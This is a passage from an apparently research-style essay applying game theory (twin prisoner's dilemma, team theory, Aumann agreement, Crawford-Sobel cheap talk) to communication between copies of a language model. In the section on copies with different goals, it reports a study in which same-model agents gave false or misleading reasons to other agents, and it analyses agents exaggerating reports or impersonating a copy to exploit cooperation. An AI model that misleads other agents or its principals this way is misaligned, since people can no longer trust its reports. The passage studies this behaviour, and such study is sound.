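Cooperating is better when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, that is, when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. In Lewis's version, the prize for cooperation is much larger relative to the temptation. The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, or 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. The two kinds of reasoner therefore disagree even when the replica is very unreliable.

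Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, calling his reasoning "superrationality". He argued that players who know they are all perfectly rational will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if everyone chooses it. He invited twenty friends to play the game against one another by mail, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars, and fourteen of them defected.

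Suppose A now sends B the message "I will cooperate". If B is a causal reasoner, it still defects, because defecting is better whether or not the message is true. B also has little reason to believe the message, since A would want B to cooperate even if A planned to defect. If B is an evidential reasoner who knows that A is an exact copy at temperature 0, q was already 1 before the message came, and B was going to cooperate anyway. B also expected the message, because it had just sent the same one itself.

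This assumes that the copies care only about the points. A model trained to keep its word may cooperate because it promised to. Breaking the promise then lowers the model's payoff, so the message is no longer cheap talk and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Binmore's objection

In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore compares appeals to symmetry with a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: what if everybody behaved like that? He agrees that it would be bad, but replies, "I am not everybody; I am just me." In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he calls the argument for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

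Applied to the copies, the objection is that the argument for cooperating considers only the two outcomes in which both copies act alike and picks the better one. On this view, neither copy may use the fact that they will act alike as a premise while it is still deciding, because that fact is a result of their reasoning. A player who really has two options has to consider all four outcomes, and defecting is then the better choice again. If A can't act differently from B, it doesn't have the options that the prisoner's dilemma gives its players, so the two are not playing that game.

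The objection is strong for people, since no two people are replicas in the required sense. But exact copies of a model at temperature 0 cannot act differently from each other.

A developer who writes one prompt for both copies faces a different decision, because the prompt causes both actions. The developer is choosing between 3 points for each copy and 1 point for each, so even a causal reasoner would write a prompt that makes the copies cooperate. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the decision under discussion is a single copy's or that of whoever decides how all the copies behave.

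Small differences between the copies weaken the argument for cooperating. Twins no longer have to play alike if they can see a number that tells them apart, a point made in the discussion of *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*. So the names that help copies divide jobs also remove the guarantee that q is 1.

Random draws also weaken the evidential argument for cooperating. If both copies cooperate 80% of the time by independent draws, and both know this, then B is 80% likely to cooperate whether A cooperates or defects. Cooperating earns A 2.4 points on average and defecting earns it 4.2, so the evidential reasoner defects as well. Lewis notes the same exception, writing that defecting is rational under every conception of rationality when both players are apt to choose at random.

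### Messages as evidence of sameness

So far we have assumed that B knows what A is, but often it won't. An agent that receives a message over a network may not know whether a copy of itself or some other model wrote it. In that case, even a message with predictable wording can carry information.

The numbers in this example are invented. B is an evidential reasoner and gives a probability of 0.4 to A being its twin. It expects a twin to act as it does with probability 0.95, and any other agent with probability 0.5. Before any message,

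q = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68.

This is below 5/7, so B would defect. Then a message arrives that a twin would send with probability 0.9 and another agent with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is a twin rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54 = 2/3,

and the match probability rises to

q = 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The message raises q above 5/7, so B now cooperates. B's expected score from cooperating rises from 2.04 to 2.40, while its expected score from defecting falls from 2.28 to 1.80. If no message had come, the probability of a twin would have dropped to about 9% and q to 0.54.

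A remark about the weather would work as well as "I will cooperate", provided that twins are three times as likely as others to send it. On average, B learns 0.28 bits from whether the message arrives, and all of that information is about whether A is a twin. This is consistent with the result that messages between exact copies carry zero bits, because that result assumes the receiver already knows the sender is a copy. A causal reasoner learns the same 0.28 bits but defects whether or not the message arrives.

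With these numbers, B cooperates only if it thinks the sender is at least 48% likely to be a twin. For the message to make B cooperate, a twin must be at least 1.36 times as likely as another agent to send it. If other agents send it with a probability above 0.66, the message doesn't change B's choice.

### Imitators

An agent that plans to defect gets 5 points if B cooperates and only 1 if B defects. If it can find out which message persuades B to cooperate, it will send that message.

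Biologists and economists call this the secret handshake problem. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes a population that has settled on the worse of two stable ways of playing a game. A mutant then sends a signal that doesn't itself affect payoffs, and plays the better way against opponents who send the same signal and the old way against everyone else. In a game where both players want to match, the mutants do as well as everyone else against the old population and better among themselves, so they spread. An imitator that sent the signal but played the old way would only fail to match the mutants.

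In a single prisoner's dilemma, an imitator does profit, and Robson finds that cooperation can arise for a time but can't last. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) describes a repeating cycle. Mutants with a handshake invade a population of defectors. Then other mutants copy the handshake, defect against everyone and take over, and a group with a new handshake can start the cycle again. In this model, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. The abstract of the later journal version gives only "a positive fraction of the time". In Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations, cooperation generally does better when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when the gain from defecting alone is small.

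In his review, which concerns repeated games, Binmore writes that cooperation can evolve as long as a mutant can recognize a copy of itself. This is compatible with his objection to the twin argument, because no player has to treat its own choice as evidence of another's. A mutant that cooperates only with its own kind responds to something it observes, and its offspring multiply because of the points it earns.

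A copy of a language model could use a handshake that is harder to imitate. B could send A a fresh, random passage, ask for the continuation at temperature 0, and compare the reply with its own continuation. A different model would probably get it wrong, but an impostor could pass the passage on to a real copy and return that copy's answer. A correct reply shows only that the same weights produced it, and a copy with private instructions to defect could give the same reply.

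### When an announced intention is credible

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even an agreement both players would want to keep may give neither any information about what the other will do. In his example, each player chooses a joint plan or a safe one. Each gets 9 if both choose the joint plan and 7 if both choose the safe one. If they choose differently, the player who chose the joint plan gets 0 and the other gets 8.

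Both playing the joint plan is an equilibrium, and the better one for both players. But Aumann argues that the message "Let's both do the joint plan" shouldn't change anyone's mind, because players would send it whatever they intend. A player who had decided to play safe would get 8 if the other player went for the joint plan and only 7 otherwise, so she too would propose it. A careful player chooses the joint plan only if the other is at least 7/8 likely to do so.

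This problem doesn't arise with the two jobs, because A wants B to believe "I'll do the repair" only if A plans to do it. If A secretly plans to write the letters instead, a B that believes the message will write them too, and both lose.

| Game | Would the sender keep its word if the other believed it? | Does a sender with other plans want the other to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs | Yes | No |
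| Aumann's game | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |

Farrell's kind of talk works best in the first game, where both answers favour an honest announcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, both answers count against an honest announcement. Aumann's game lies in between, and the effect of a message there depends on what else the players know about each other.

If A and B are exact copies, B has just written the same proposal of the joint plan that it receives from A, so it can infer A's intention from its own. If B intended to follow the joint plan when it wrote the proposal, so did A, and following the plan is then B's best reply, even for a causal reasoner. B could have worked this out without the message, because the inference relies on the match between the copies. If A has instructions that B can't see, B can no longer make this inference and must return to Aumann's question of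 what A would have said if it had intended to play safe.

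## Copies with the same goal and different contexts

Now suppose A and B want the same outcome but read different files. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, so B can take A's reports at face value. A report is more useful the harder its content would have been for B to guess, and the more B's work depends on it.

### Guessing what the other copy found

Suppose A is repairing the storage code and B is repairing the printing code. B also has to reserve a test server for when A finishes. A has read the storage code and knows how long its repair will take. B has not read it, but the same programmers wrote both halves, so the state of the printing code gives B a clue about how long A will need.

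Let X_A and X_B be the times the two halves will take, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose both follow a normal distribution. Their correlation ρ is 1 if the two times always match and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If B reserves the server for time g, the pair's loss is (X_A − g)².

Without a message, B's best guess is ρX_B, and the average loss is

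E[(X_A − ρX_B)²] = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

After a full report from A the loss is zero, so the report is worth 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Value of a full report | Bits needed to cut the loss to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 |

The last column applies to a long series of such reports and uses the formula ½ log₂((1 − ρ²)/0.01) bits per number, which follows from Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv's 1976 work. Again, A can send this few bits without seeing B's number. As the correlation rises, the value of a report falls faster than its length. At a correlation of 0.9, a report is worth 81% less than at 0 but is only 36% shorter.

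Shared context is one source of the correlation. Suppose both times depend on a shared part S, such as a design document that both copies have, and on private parts P_A and P_B:

X_A = √ρ S + √(1 − ρ) P_A, X_B = √ρ S + √(1 − ρ) P_B.

If B knows only the total X_B, the report is worth 1 − ρ² as before. If B can also see the shared part S separately, it guesses √ρ S, and its average loss without a report is only 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, seeing S lowers the value of a report from 0.19 to 0.10. So a copy needs messages less when it can tell which parts of its context are shared.

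### When to stay silent

Messages take tokens and time, so suppose each report adds c to the loss. If A must either always report or never report, it should report when 1 − ρ² is greater than c. If c is 0.19, A should stay silent when the correlation ρ is above 0.9.

A can do better by looking at its own number x first. If A says nothing and B guesses ρX_B, the loss A should expect is

(1 − ρ²)²x² + ρ²(1 − ρ²),

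because, given x, B's signal has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². A should report when this exceeds c. Take the cost at which always reporting and never reporting come out equal, c = 1 − ρ². The rule then becomes very simple: report if x is more than one standard deviation from average. That happens 32% of the time.

With uncorrelated signals, this rule cuts the total of losses and message costs from 1 to 0.52. At a correlation of 0.9, it only cuts the total from 0.19 to 0.17, since B's guess was already good. If B knows the rule, it can also infer from A's silence that nothing unusual has happened and improve its guess a little.

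### When one copy's work depends on the other's

In the server example, only B needed information from the other copy: A's number. Team theory covers the general case, in which several agents share one goal and each acts on its own information. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it in drafts such as *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) and in a 1972 book.

In a simple quadratic team, A chooses a number a and B chooses b, and the payoff to both together is

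2aX_A + 2bX_B − a² − b² + 2qab.

Here a and b could be how much each copy rewrites its half of the program, and X_A and X_B how much each half needs rewriting. The number q, between −1 and 1, is the interdependence. It is positive if rewriting one half makes rewriting the other more useful, as when both have to adopt a new date format. It is negative if rewriting one half makes rewriting the other less useful, as when either copy could remove the double correction. If q is 0, each copy can ignore what the other does.

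Without messages, A's best choice is X_A plus q times the b it expects, and likewise for B. Solving the two equations together gives a = X_A/(1 − qρ) and b = X_B/(1 − qρ), with an average payoff of 2/(1 − qρ). If the copies exchange their signals, A chooses (X_A + qX_B)/(1 − q²), B does the same with the signals reversed, and the payoff rises to 2(1 + qρ)/(1 − q²). As a share of the payoff without messages, the gain is

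q²/(1 − q²) × (1 − ρ²).

The second factor is the value of a report from the server example. The first depends only on the interdependence.

| Correlation ρ | Gain if q = 0 | Gain if q = ±0.5 | Gain if q = ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 426% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 320% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 6% | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two copies that have read almost the same files can therefore gain more from talking than two that have read unrelated files, if their work is closely connected. A message in one direction often provides most of the gain. With q = 0.5, a report from A to B provides half of the gain when the signals are unrelated and nearly three quarters when their correlation is 0.9.

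*How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998) uses team theory to study whether an organisation should hire people with similar or different backgrounds. In the quadratic team, the payoff without messages is 2/(1 − qρ). If q is positive, the payoff rises with the correlation ρ, so similar contexts help copies whose actions have to fit together. If q is negative, it falls as ρ rises, so different contexts help copies whose actions can replace each other.

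These formulas rely on a 1962 result by Radner, which *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts. When signals are normally distributed and the payoff is quadratic, some optimal rules are linear, meaning that each agent multiplies its signals by fixed numbers. *Communication and Influence* extends this kind of model to any number of agents who must spend resources to communicate, and relates each agent's influence to the measure behind Google's PageRank.

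Outside such special cases, finding the best rules is hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that act and talk over many steps and maximise their total reward minus the cost of messages. It shows that this problem is also intractable in general, but gives faster algorithms for some teams in which an agent affected by another's action also has the information that action was based on.

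### Identical weights as a common prior

So far the copies have known exactly how their signals relate, but real copies have to judge what another copy's conclusion implies about evidence they haven't seen. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two ideal reasoners have the same prior (their beliefs before seeing any evidence), and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

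To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability is p and B's is q. The copies must then be in one of a certain set of situations. This set is made up of whole groups of situations that look the same to A, and A's probability is p in every group, so the average over the set is p. The set is also made up of whole groups that look the same to B, so by the same reasoning the average is q. Both averages use the same prior over the same set, so p equals q.

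Cowen and Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, describe people with common priors as people who would believe the same thing given the same information. Copies with identical weights fit this description, since they give the same answer in the same context. A thought experiment in Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* makes the fit look even closer. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, and before that cause took effect their priors were the same. Tracing such causes back in people ends in speculation about genes, but for A and B it ends at a definite moment, when both had the same weights and neither had read anything.

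But Aumann's theorem also requires each copy to update from its prior by the rules of probability, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee that. A model might count the first document it reads at full strength and the second at half strength. In this example, a log favors a fault in the storage code over one in the printing code by 4 to 1, and a test report favors the printing code by 4 to 1. Copy A reads the log first, so the report counts only as a factor of two, the square root of four, and A puts the odds of a storage fault at 2 to 1, or 67%. Copy B reads the report first and arrives at 33%. The copies have the same weights and the same information, but telling each other their answers won't resolve the disagreement.

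Instructions cause a similar problem. If A's prompt instructs it to assume the worst, A reports a higher probability of data loss without having seen more evidence of it. B will overreact to the report unless it has learned of the instruction and allows for it.

The theorem also requires each copy to know what the other might have seen. Aaronson points out that messages are useless if the agents don't know how each other's information divides up the possibilities, because they can't tell what a message rules out. Identical weights help because B could, in principle, go through the files A might have read and work out what A would say after each.

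A result that Aaronson credits to Hanson offers a way to test whether copies behave like reasoners with a common prior. If A tells B that its probability is 90%, and both reason correctly from a common prior, A should expect B's new probability to be 90% on average. B may end up at 85% or 95%, depending on its private evidence, but it shouldn't just move a little way towards A. A developer could collect many cases in which A says 90% and average B's revised answers. An average of 70% would show that the copies don't behave like reasoners with a common prior. Identical weights make a common prior a better assumption for copies than for two people, but it is still an assumption about how the model reasons.

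### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge but doesn't explain how agents reach it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that exchanging probabilities is enough to reach it if the number of possible situations is finite. The agents take turns stating their current probabilities, each updating on what the other said, and they agree after finitely many steps.

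Suppose the bug is equally likely to be in any of nine functions. Functions 3 and 4 write to the database, and the copies want to know whether the bug is in one of those two. A's test shows whether the bug is in functions 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B's test shows whether it is in functions 1–4, functions 5–8 or function 9. Both copies know how both tests work, but each sees only its own result. The bug is actually in function 1.

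A has narrowed the bug down to functions 1–3 and says "one third". B has narrowed it down to functions 1–4. A's answer rules out only functions 7–9, which B had already excluded, so B says "one half". B's answer shows that the bug is in functions 1–4, which A already knew, so A says "one third" again. If the bug were in function 4, A would now be certain of that, so B rules out function 4 and also says "one third".

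A's second message changes B's mind even though it repeats the first word for word. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that for any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree. A program that deleted repeated messages between copies could end such a conversation before the copies agree.

How long can this take? Aaronson's answer is that for two agents to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

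1/(δε²)

messages suffice. To come within a quarter of each other in at least three quarters of cases takes at most 64 messages. For a tenth in nine tenths of cases the limit is 1,000. It doesn't depend on how much private evidence they have. In the proof, he follows the average square of the agents' estimates. Every message sent while they still disagree too much raises this average by more than δε², and it can't exceed 1.

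The messages can also be as short as two bits each. Aaronson adds an imaginary listener who has the same prior and hears every message but has no private evidence, much like a third copy with only the shared context. Each agent says "high", "low" or "medium", depending on whether its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the listener's, more than ε/4 below it, or in between. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²). The constant in his proof is 3,072, though he didn't try to lower it.

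Exchanging estimates in this way isn't always efficient. Aaronson constructs cases where it takes almost 1/ε² messages, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. A different method settles the same cases with two messages of a few bits each. He also shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones, but the time they need grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he accepts is impractical.

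### Agreement without accuracy

Aaronson's bound is so low because the agents only have to agree with each other. Suppose A and B each see one of two fair coins and want to know whether exactly one landed heads. Both say 50%, so they agree at once without learning anything. As in the earlier exclusive-or example, they could have answered the question by telling each other what they saw.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such failures are rare. With probability 1, a single step of their procedure brings the agents to the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. In the coin example, if B's coin lands heads 55% of the time instead of 50%, A says 45% after seeing heads and 55% after seeing tails, so B can infer A's coin from A's number. But B can only do this if A's number is precise enough. If B's coin landed heads 50.1% of the time, A's two possible answers would be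 49.9% and 50.1%, and a model that rounds to whole percentages would say 50% in both cases.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, one agent's evidence must add less the more the other already knows, and this must stay true throughout the conversation. Under this condition, Aaronson's two-bit method brings both agents within ε of the right estimate using on the order of 1/ε³ bits. Another method needs only about log(1/ε) bits. Once the agents nearly agree, they also stay fairly close to agreement. Copies that have read overlapping logs of one fault come nearer to meeting this condition than copies that each hold one of the coins.

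### Sending probabilities or chosen actions

Copies that have to act often tell each other only what they would do, such as "I'd repair the storage code". *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who reach agreement by exchanging what they expect the best action to be. This exchange can take arbitrarily many bits in some problems that a short conversation could solve. The resulting payoff also falls exponentially with the number of bits that the problem itself requires.

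Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare messages about actions directly with messages about probabilities. Their theoretical example has two agents and a chain of facts b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A knows the odd-numbered facts and B the even-numbered ones. Multiplying the first j facts gives S_j, and the probability that action 1 is right, rather than action 0, is

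p = ½ + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K,

with positive weights α_j that add up to less than ½. Apart from the first term, every term depends on facts from both agents.

Take three facts with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and let b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. Then S₁ = +1, S₂ = −1 and S₃ = −1, so p is 0.45 and action 0 is the better choice.

| Message | Probability exchange | Action exchange |
|---|---|---|
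| A's first | 0.70 | Action 1 |
| B's reply | 0.55 | Action 1 |
| A's second | 0.45, so action 0 | Action 1 |

If B sends 0.55, A can tell that b₂ is −1, because B would have sent 0.85 if b₂ were +1. If B sends "action 1" instead, A can't tell which value b₂ has, and A's estimate stays at 0.70.

Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging exact probabilities recovers the full-information answer after K messages, as long as different facts lead to different running totals. The k-th message reduces the excess squared error by α_k². In the example with three facts, the error falls from 0.0725 to 0.0325, then to 0.01 and then to zero. If the agents exchange actions instead, every message repeats b₁ whenever α₁ is greater than α₂. In the same example, their final choice then differs from the full-information choice in a quarter of cases. Those cases are close calls, so the agents still choose correctly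 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% with full information.

Probabilities work here because different states of the evidence produce different probabilities. B could achieve the same by sending b₂, which is a single bit. In longer chains, one number has to encode everything said so far, so the agents have to state and read it more and more precisely.

To test the theory, Shi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on chains of 30 facts. Over five rounds, error fell as predicted when the networks sent probabilities, but stopped falling after the first round when they sent actions. Each round used a newly trained network, so the networks were not copies with identical weights. They learned what the messages implied from many labelled examples.

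### When the reported probabilities are wrong

The theorem assumes that the agents report correct probabilities. Shi and colleagues also consider reports that are too confident, not confident enough, or biased towards the other agent's last report. In the example above, suppose B adds to its report 0.8 times the amount by which A's report of 0.70 exceeds ½. B then reports 0.71 instead of 0.55. A expects either 0.85 or 0.55, and because 0.71 is closer to 0.85, it concludes that b₂ is +1. A's final estimate for action 1 is 0.95, although the evidence supports 0.45.

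A correction can undo a bias in reported probabilities if different probabilities always produce different reports. Shi and colleagues fit such a correction to past conversations with known answers, using both the new report and the previous one. Copies with identical weights presumably share their biases, but that helps only if the receiver can recognise and reverse them.

The experiment used six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents saw half the squares, and the pair had to agree on each move. Small transformers trained for the task solved more mazes with each additional round of messages when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Off-the-shelf language models did not show this advantage. Stating probabilities in words worked no better than stating actions, or worked worse, for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and it helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly.

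After correction, the average success rate with stated probabilities at least doubled for all four models. Some of that improvement had little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the evaluation also tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. The rule did about as well as the correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The evaluation used only 30 mazes, and the models were small or more than a year old.

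Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send full written messages. Success dropped to nearly zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the full message as with only the probabilities it contains, but these models did better with the probabilities alone.

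## Copies with different goals

B again has to reserve a test server for A's repair, but this time the two copies work for different teams. B works for the team that owns the server and wants to reserve exactly as much time as the repair takes. A works for the storage team and wants an extra half hour in case something goes wrong. Only A has read the storage code and knows how long the repair will take. When A writes "I need seven hours", B can't tell whether six and a half would be enough.

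### How copies come to want different things

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for cooperation between agents, calls a session "multi-principal" if at least two independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the others' agents. If A and B have the same principal, that principal can end a dispute between them with an order. Otherwise the principals have to agree or find an arbiter they both accept.

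In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in those two markets had the same weights but different system prompts, each drawing on an interview with the employee that agent represented. In one case, the seller's copy asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's copy offered $55, and they settled on $65.

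A single principal can also create conflict by giving copies opposing roles, such as the hurried builder and cautious reviewer described earlier, or by telling every copy to put its own task first.

Copies with identical weights can still have these conflicts, because their goals here come from the context. B would also ask for the extra half hour if it had A's instructions. Knowing this may help B interpret A's request, but B still has its own instructions to follow.

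*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) puts copies in a sharper conflict. In each run, personal agents that all use the same model decide which tasks four employees of a simulated company will work on. Private messages show that Alice and Carol each want to avoid Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents have instructions to keep private matters private, while other agents keep asking for reasons. Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, for example that the other task suited their employee better. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither Alice's nor Carol's agent gave way.

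Taraz and colleagues designed the situation so that no agent could be honest, keep the secret and get its way all at once. The result of 107 out of 135 therefore doesn't estimate how often agents mislead each other in ordinary work, but it does show that sharing a model doesn't guarantee honest reports.

### Why exact reports fail

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such conflicts. A sender who knows a fact θ sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The message is cheap talk. In the most widely used version, the receiver's loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)². The bias b is the distance between the actions they want. Both know b and how likely each value of θ is, but only the sender knows θ.

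In the server example, θ is the length of the repair, *a* is the length of the reservation and *b* is half an hour. The repair takes between 0 and 10 hours, with all lengths equally likely.

Suppose A's messages allowed B to work out the exact length of a repair. B would reserve six hours for a six-hour repair. But A wants six and a half, and can get it by sending the message it would send for a repair of six and a half hours. B can't fix this by discounting A's reports, because A does best by adding half an hour more than B subtracts. If B subtracts half an hour from each report, for example, A does best by adding a full hour.

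Wolitzky points out that reports can still be exact if the possible facts are far enough apart, because the sender can't exaggerate by just a little. Suppose every repair takes 2, 4, 6 or 8 hours. If A claims six hours for a four-hour repair, it gets an hour and a half more than it wants, whereas the truth leaves it only half an hour short, so A does best to tell the truth. With evenly spaced facts, this works as long as the gap between them is more than 2b.

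### Why vague reports can work

Even when A can't credibly give a number, it may be able to say "short" or "long". If "short" means less than four hours and "long" means more, B reserves the average length for each word, two hours for "short" and seven for "long". When the repair takes exactly four hours, A wants four and a half, which is halfway between two and seven, so it doesn't care which word it uses. For any shorter repair it prefers two hours, and for any longer one it prefers seven. A therefore has no reason to misuse either word.

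The dividing line is at four hours rather than in the middle of the range because A is biased upwards. "Long" has to cover a range wide enough that an A with a short repair would get far too much time by saying "long".

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one.

The intervals also cannot be arbitrarily fine. Suppose B makes either a short reservation a₁ or a longer one a₂, depending on A's message. At some repair length t, A is indifferent between them, so its ideal reservation, t + b, is halfway between a₁ and a₂. A asks for a₁ only if the repair takes at most t, and B reserves the average length of such repairs, so a₁ is at most t. The midpoint is then at least b above a₁, so a₂ is at least 2b above a₁. With a bias of half an hour, B's possible reservations are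 therefore at least an hour apart.

### How much information gets through

Let θ be uniformly distributed over a range of length L, which A divides into N intervals of lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_N. B's best action is the midpoint of the interval that A reports. At the boundary between intervals j and j + 1, one midpoint is ℓ_j/2 below and the other is ℓ_(j+1)/2 above. A's ideal is b above the boundary and has to be halfway between the two midpoints:

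b = (ℓ_(j+1) − ℓ_j)/4, so ℓ_(j+1) = ℓ_j + 4b.

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one before. Adding up all N of them gives

L = Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b.

The shortest interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < L.

The most informative equilibrium uses the largest N that satisfies this.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the variance of θ is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ/L. The variance that remains after the message is therefore (ℓ₁³ + … + ℓ_N³)/(12L), which simplifies to

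V = L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the variance that would remain with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss caused by the intervals being unequal. Without any message, the variance is L²/12.

Now measure time in units of ten hours, so that the half-hour bias is b = 0.05.

| Range of possible repair times | L | Intervals N | Variance removed by talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
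| 3 hours | 0.3 | 2 | 42% |
| 5 hours | 0.5 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 3 | 81% |
| 20 hours | 2 | 4 | 90% |

With a ten-hour range, the intervals end at 1 hour 20 minutes, 4 hours 40 minutes and 10 hours. B reserves 40 minutes, 3 hours or 7 hours 20 minutes. A's message conveys 1.4 bits about the repair, however many words A uses.

A loses from this too. Its average loss is V + b², but it would be only b² if A always reported the exact time and B believed it. So before A opens the storage code, it would gladly accept a rule that forced it to tell the truth, but once it knows the repair time, it would rather exaggerate.

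These figures describe the best case. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one. In the one-interval equilibrium, called babbling, B ignores whatever A writes.

Wolitzky explains Chen, Kartik and Sobel's reason for expecting the most informative equilibrium. A wants more time than its repair needs, so B should believe A if it says its repair is the shortest possible. In the babbling equilibrium, B always reserves five hours. If A's repair takes almost no time, A wants half an hour, so it would much rather reveal this and get no time. With two intervals, A gets two hours and would still rather reveal it. With three, A gets 40 minutes, only ten more than it wants, so it has no reason to reveal it. The equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one in which an A with the shortest repair has no reason to reveal itself.

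### The 4b threshold

Two intervals are possible only if L is greater than 4b. Below that, even the best equilibrium is babbling.

This matters for copies because shared context reduces L. If A and B know only that repairs of this kind take up to ten hours, L is ten hours. A shared design document might narrow the range to five hours, and a shared log to two. The remaining range comes from A's private context. So when copies have a conflict of interest, messages carry no information unless A's private context can move the answer across a range of more than 4b. Crawford and Sobel don't claim this. It extends their result, because their model has no shared context.

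With a bias of half an hour, the threshold is two hours. At that point B is still uncertain about the repair time, with a standard deviation of about 35 minutes, but nothing A writes can help. If the copies share a goal, there is no such threshold, and A's report has some value as long as B is uncertain at all.

The loss below the threshold is small, though. The variance there is at most (4b)²/12 = 4b²/3, only a third more than the b² that A loses when B knows the exact time. Talk fails completely only when the copies' disagreement is about as large as B's uncertainty.

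The exact figure of 4b depends on the uniform distribution, the squared losses, a bias that is the same for every θ, and there being only one number to report. With two numbers, a sender can often make a credible comparison even if it always wants the same thing from the receiver. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either good by itself. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, B might distrust A's estimates for two repairs and still believe A about which is more urgent.

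Wolitzky doubts that such comparisons are robust. The seller is honest only because it doesn't care which good it sells. Even a slight preference for one good might determine what it says.

### Teams that have to coordinate

A constant bias in one direction is also a special assumption. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies company divisions whose managers each know their own local conditions and favour their own division, but still need to coordinate. The model fits two copies that represent different teams and have to choose release dates.

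Let θ₁ be the date that suits A's team and θ₂ the one that suits B's, both measured from the average. The dates are independent, and each copy knows only its own team's. If the copies choose d₁ and d₂, A's team loses

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

and B's team loses the same with the numbers swapped. The first term is the cost of releasing on an unsuitable date and the second is the cost of releasing at different times, with δ for the importance of coordination. Each copy gives its own team's loss a weight of λ and the other's a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = ½ they have a common goal.

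The copies can either tell each other their dates and then choose, or report to a lead copy that cares equally about both teams and chooses both dates. In both cases, a copy whose team prefers a late date wants the listener to think that the date is even later, because the listener will go only part of the way. The exaggeration a copy would like to get away with is bθ, where

b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ) between the two copies, and

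b = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ) towards the lead.

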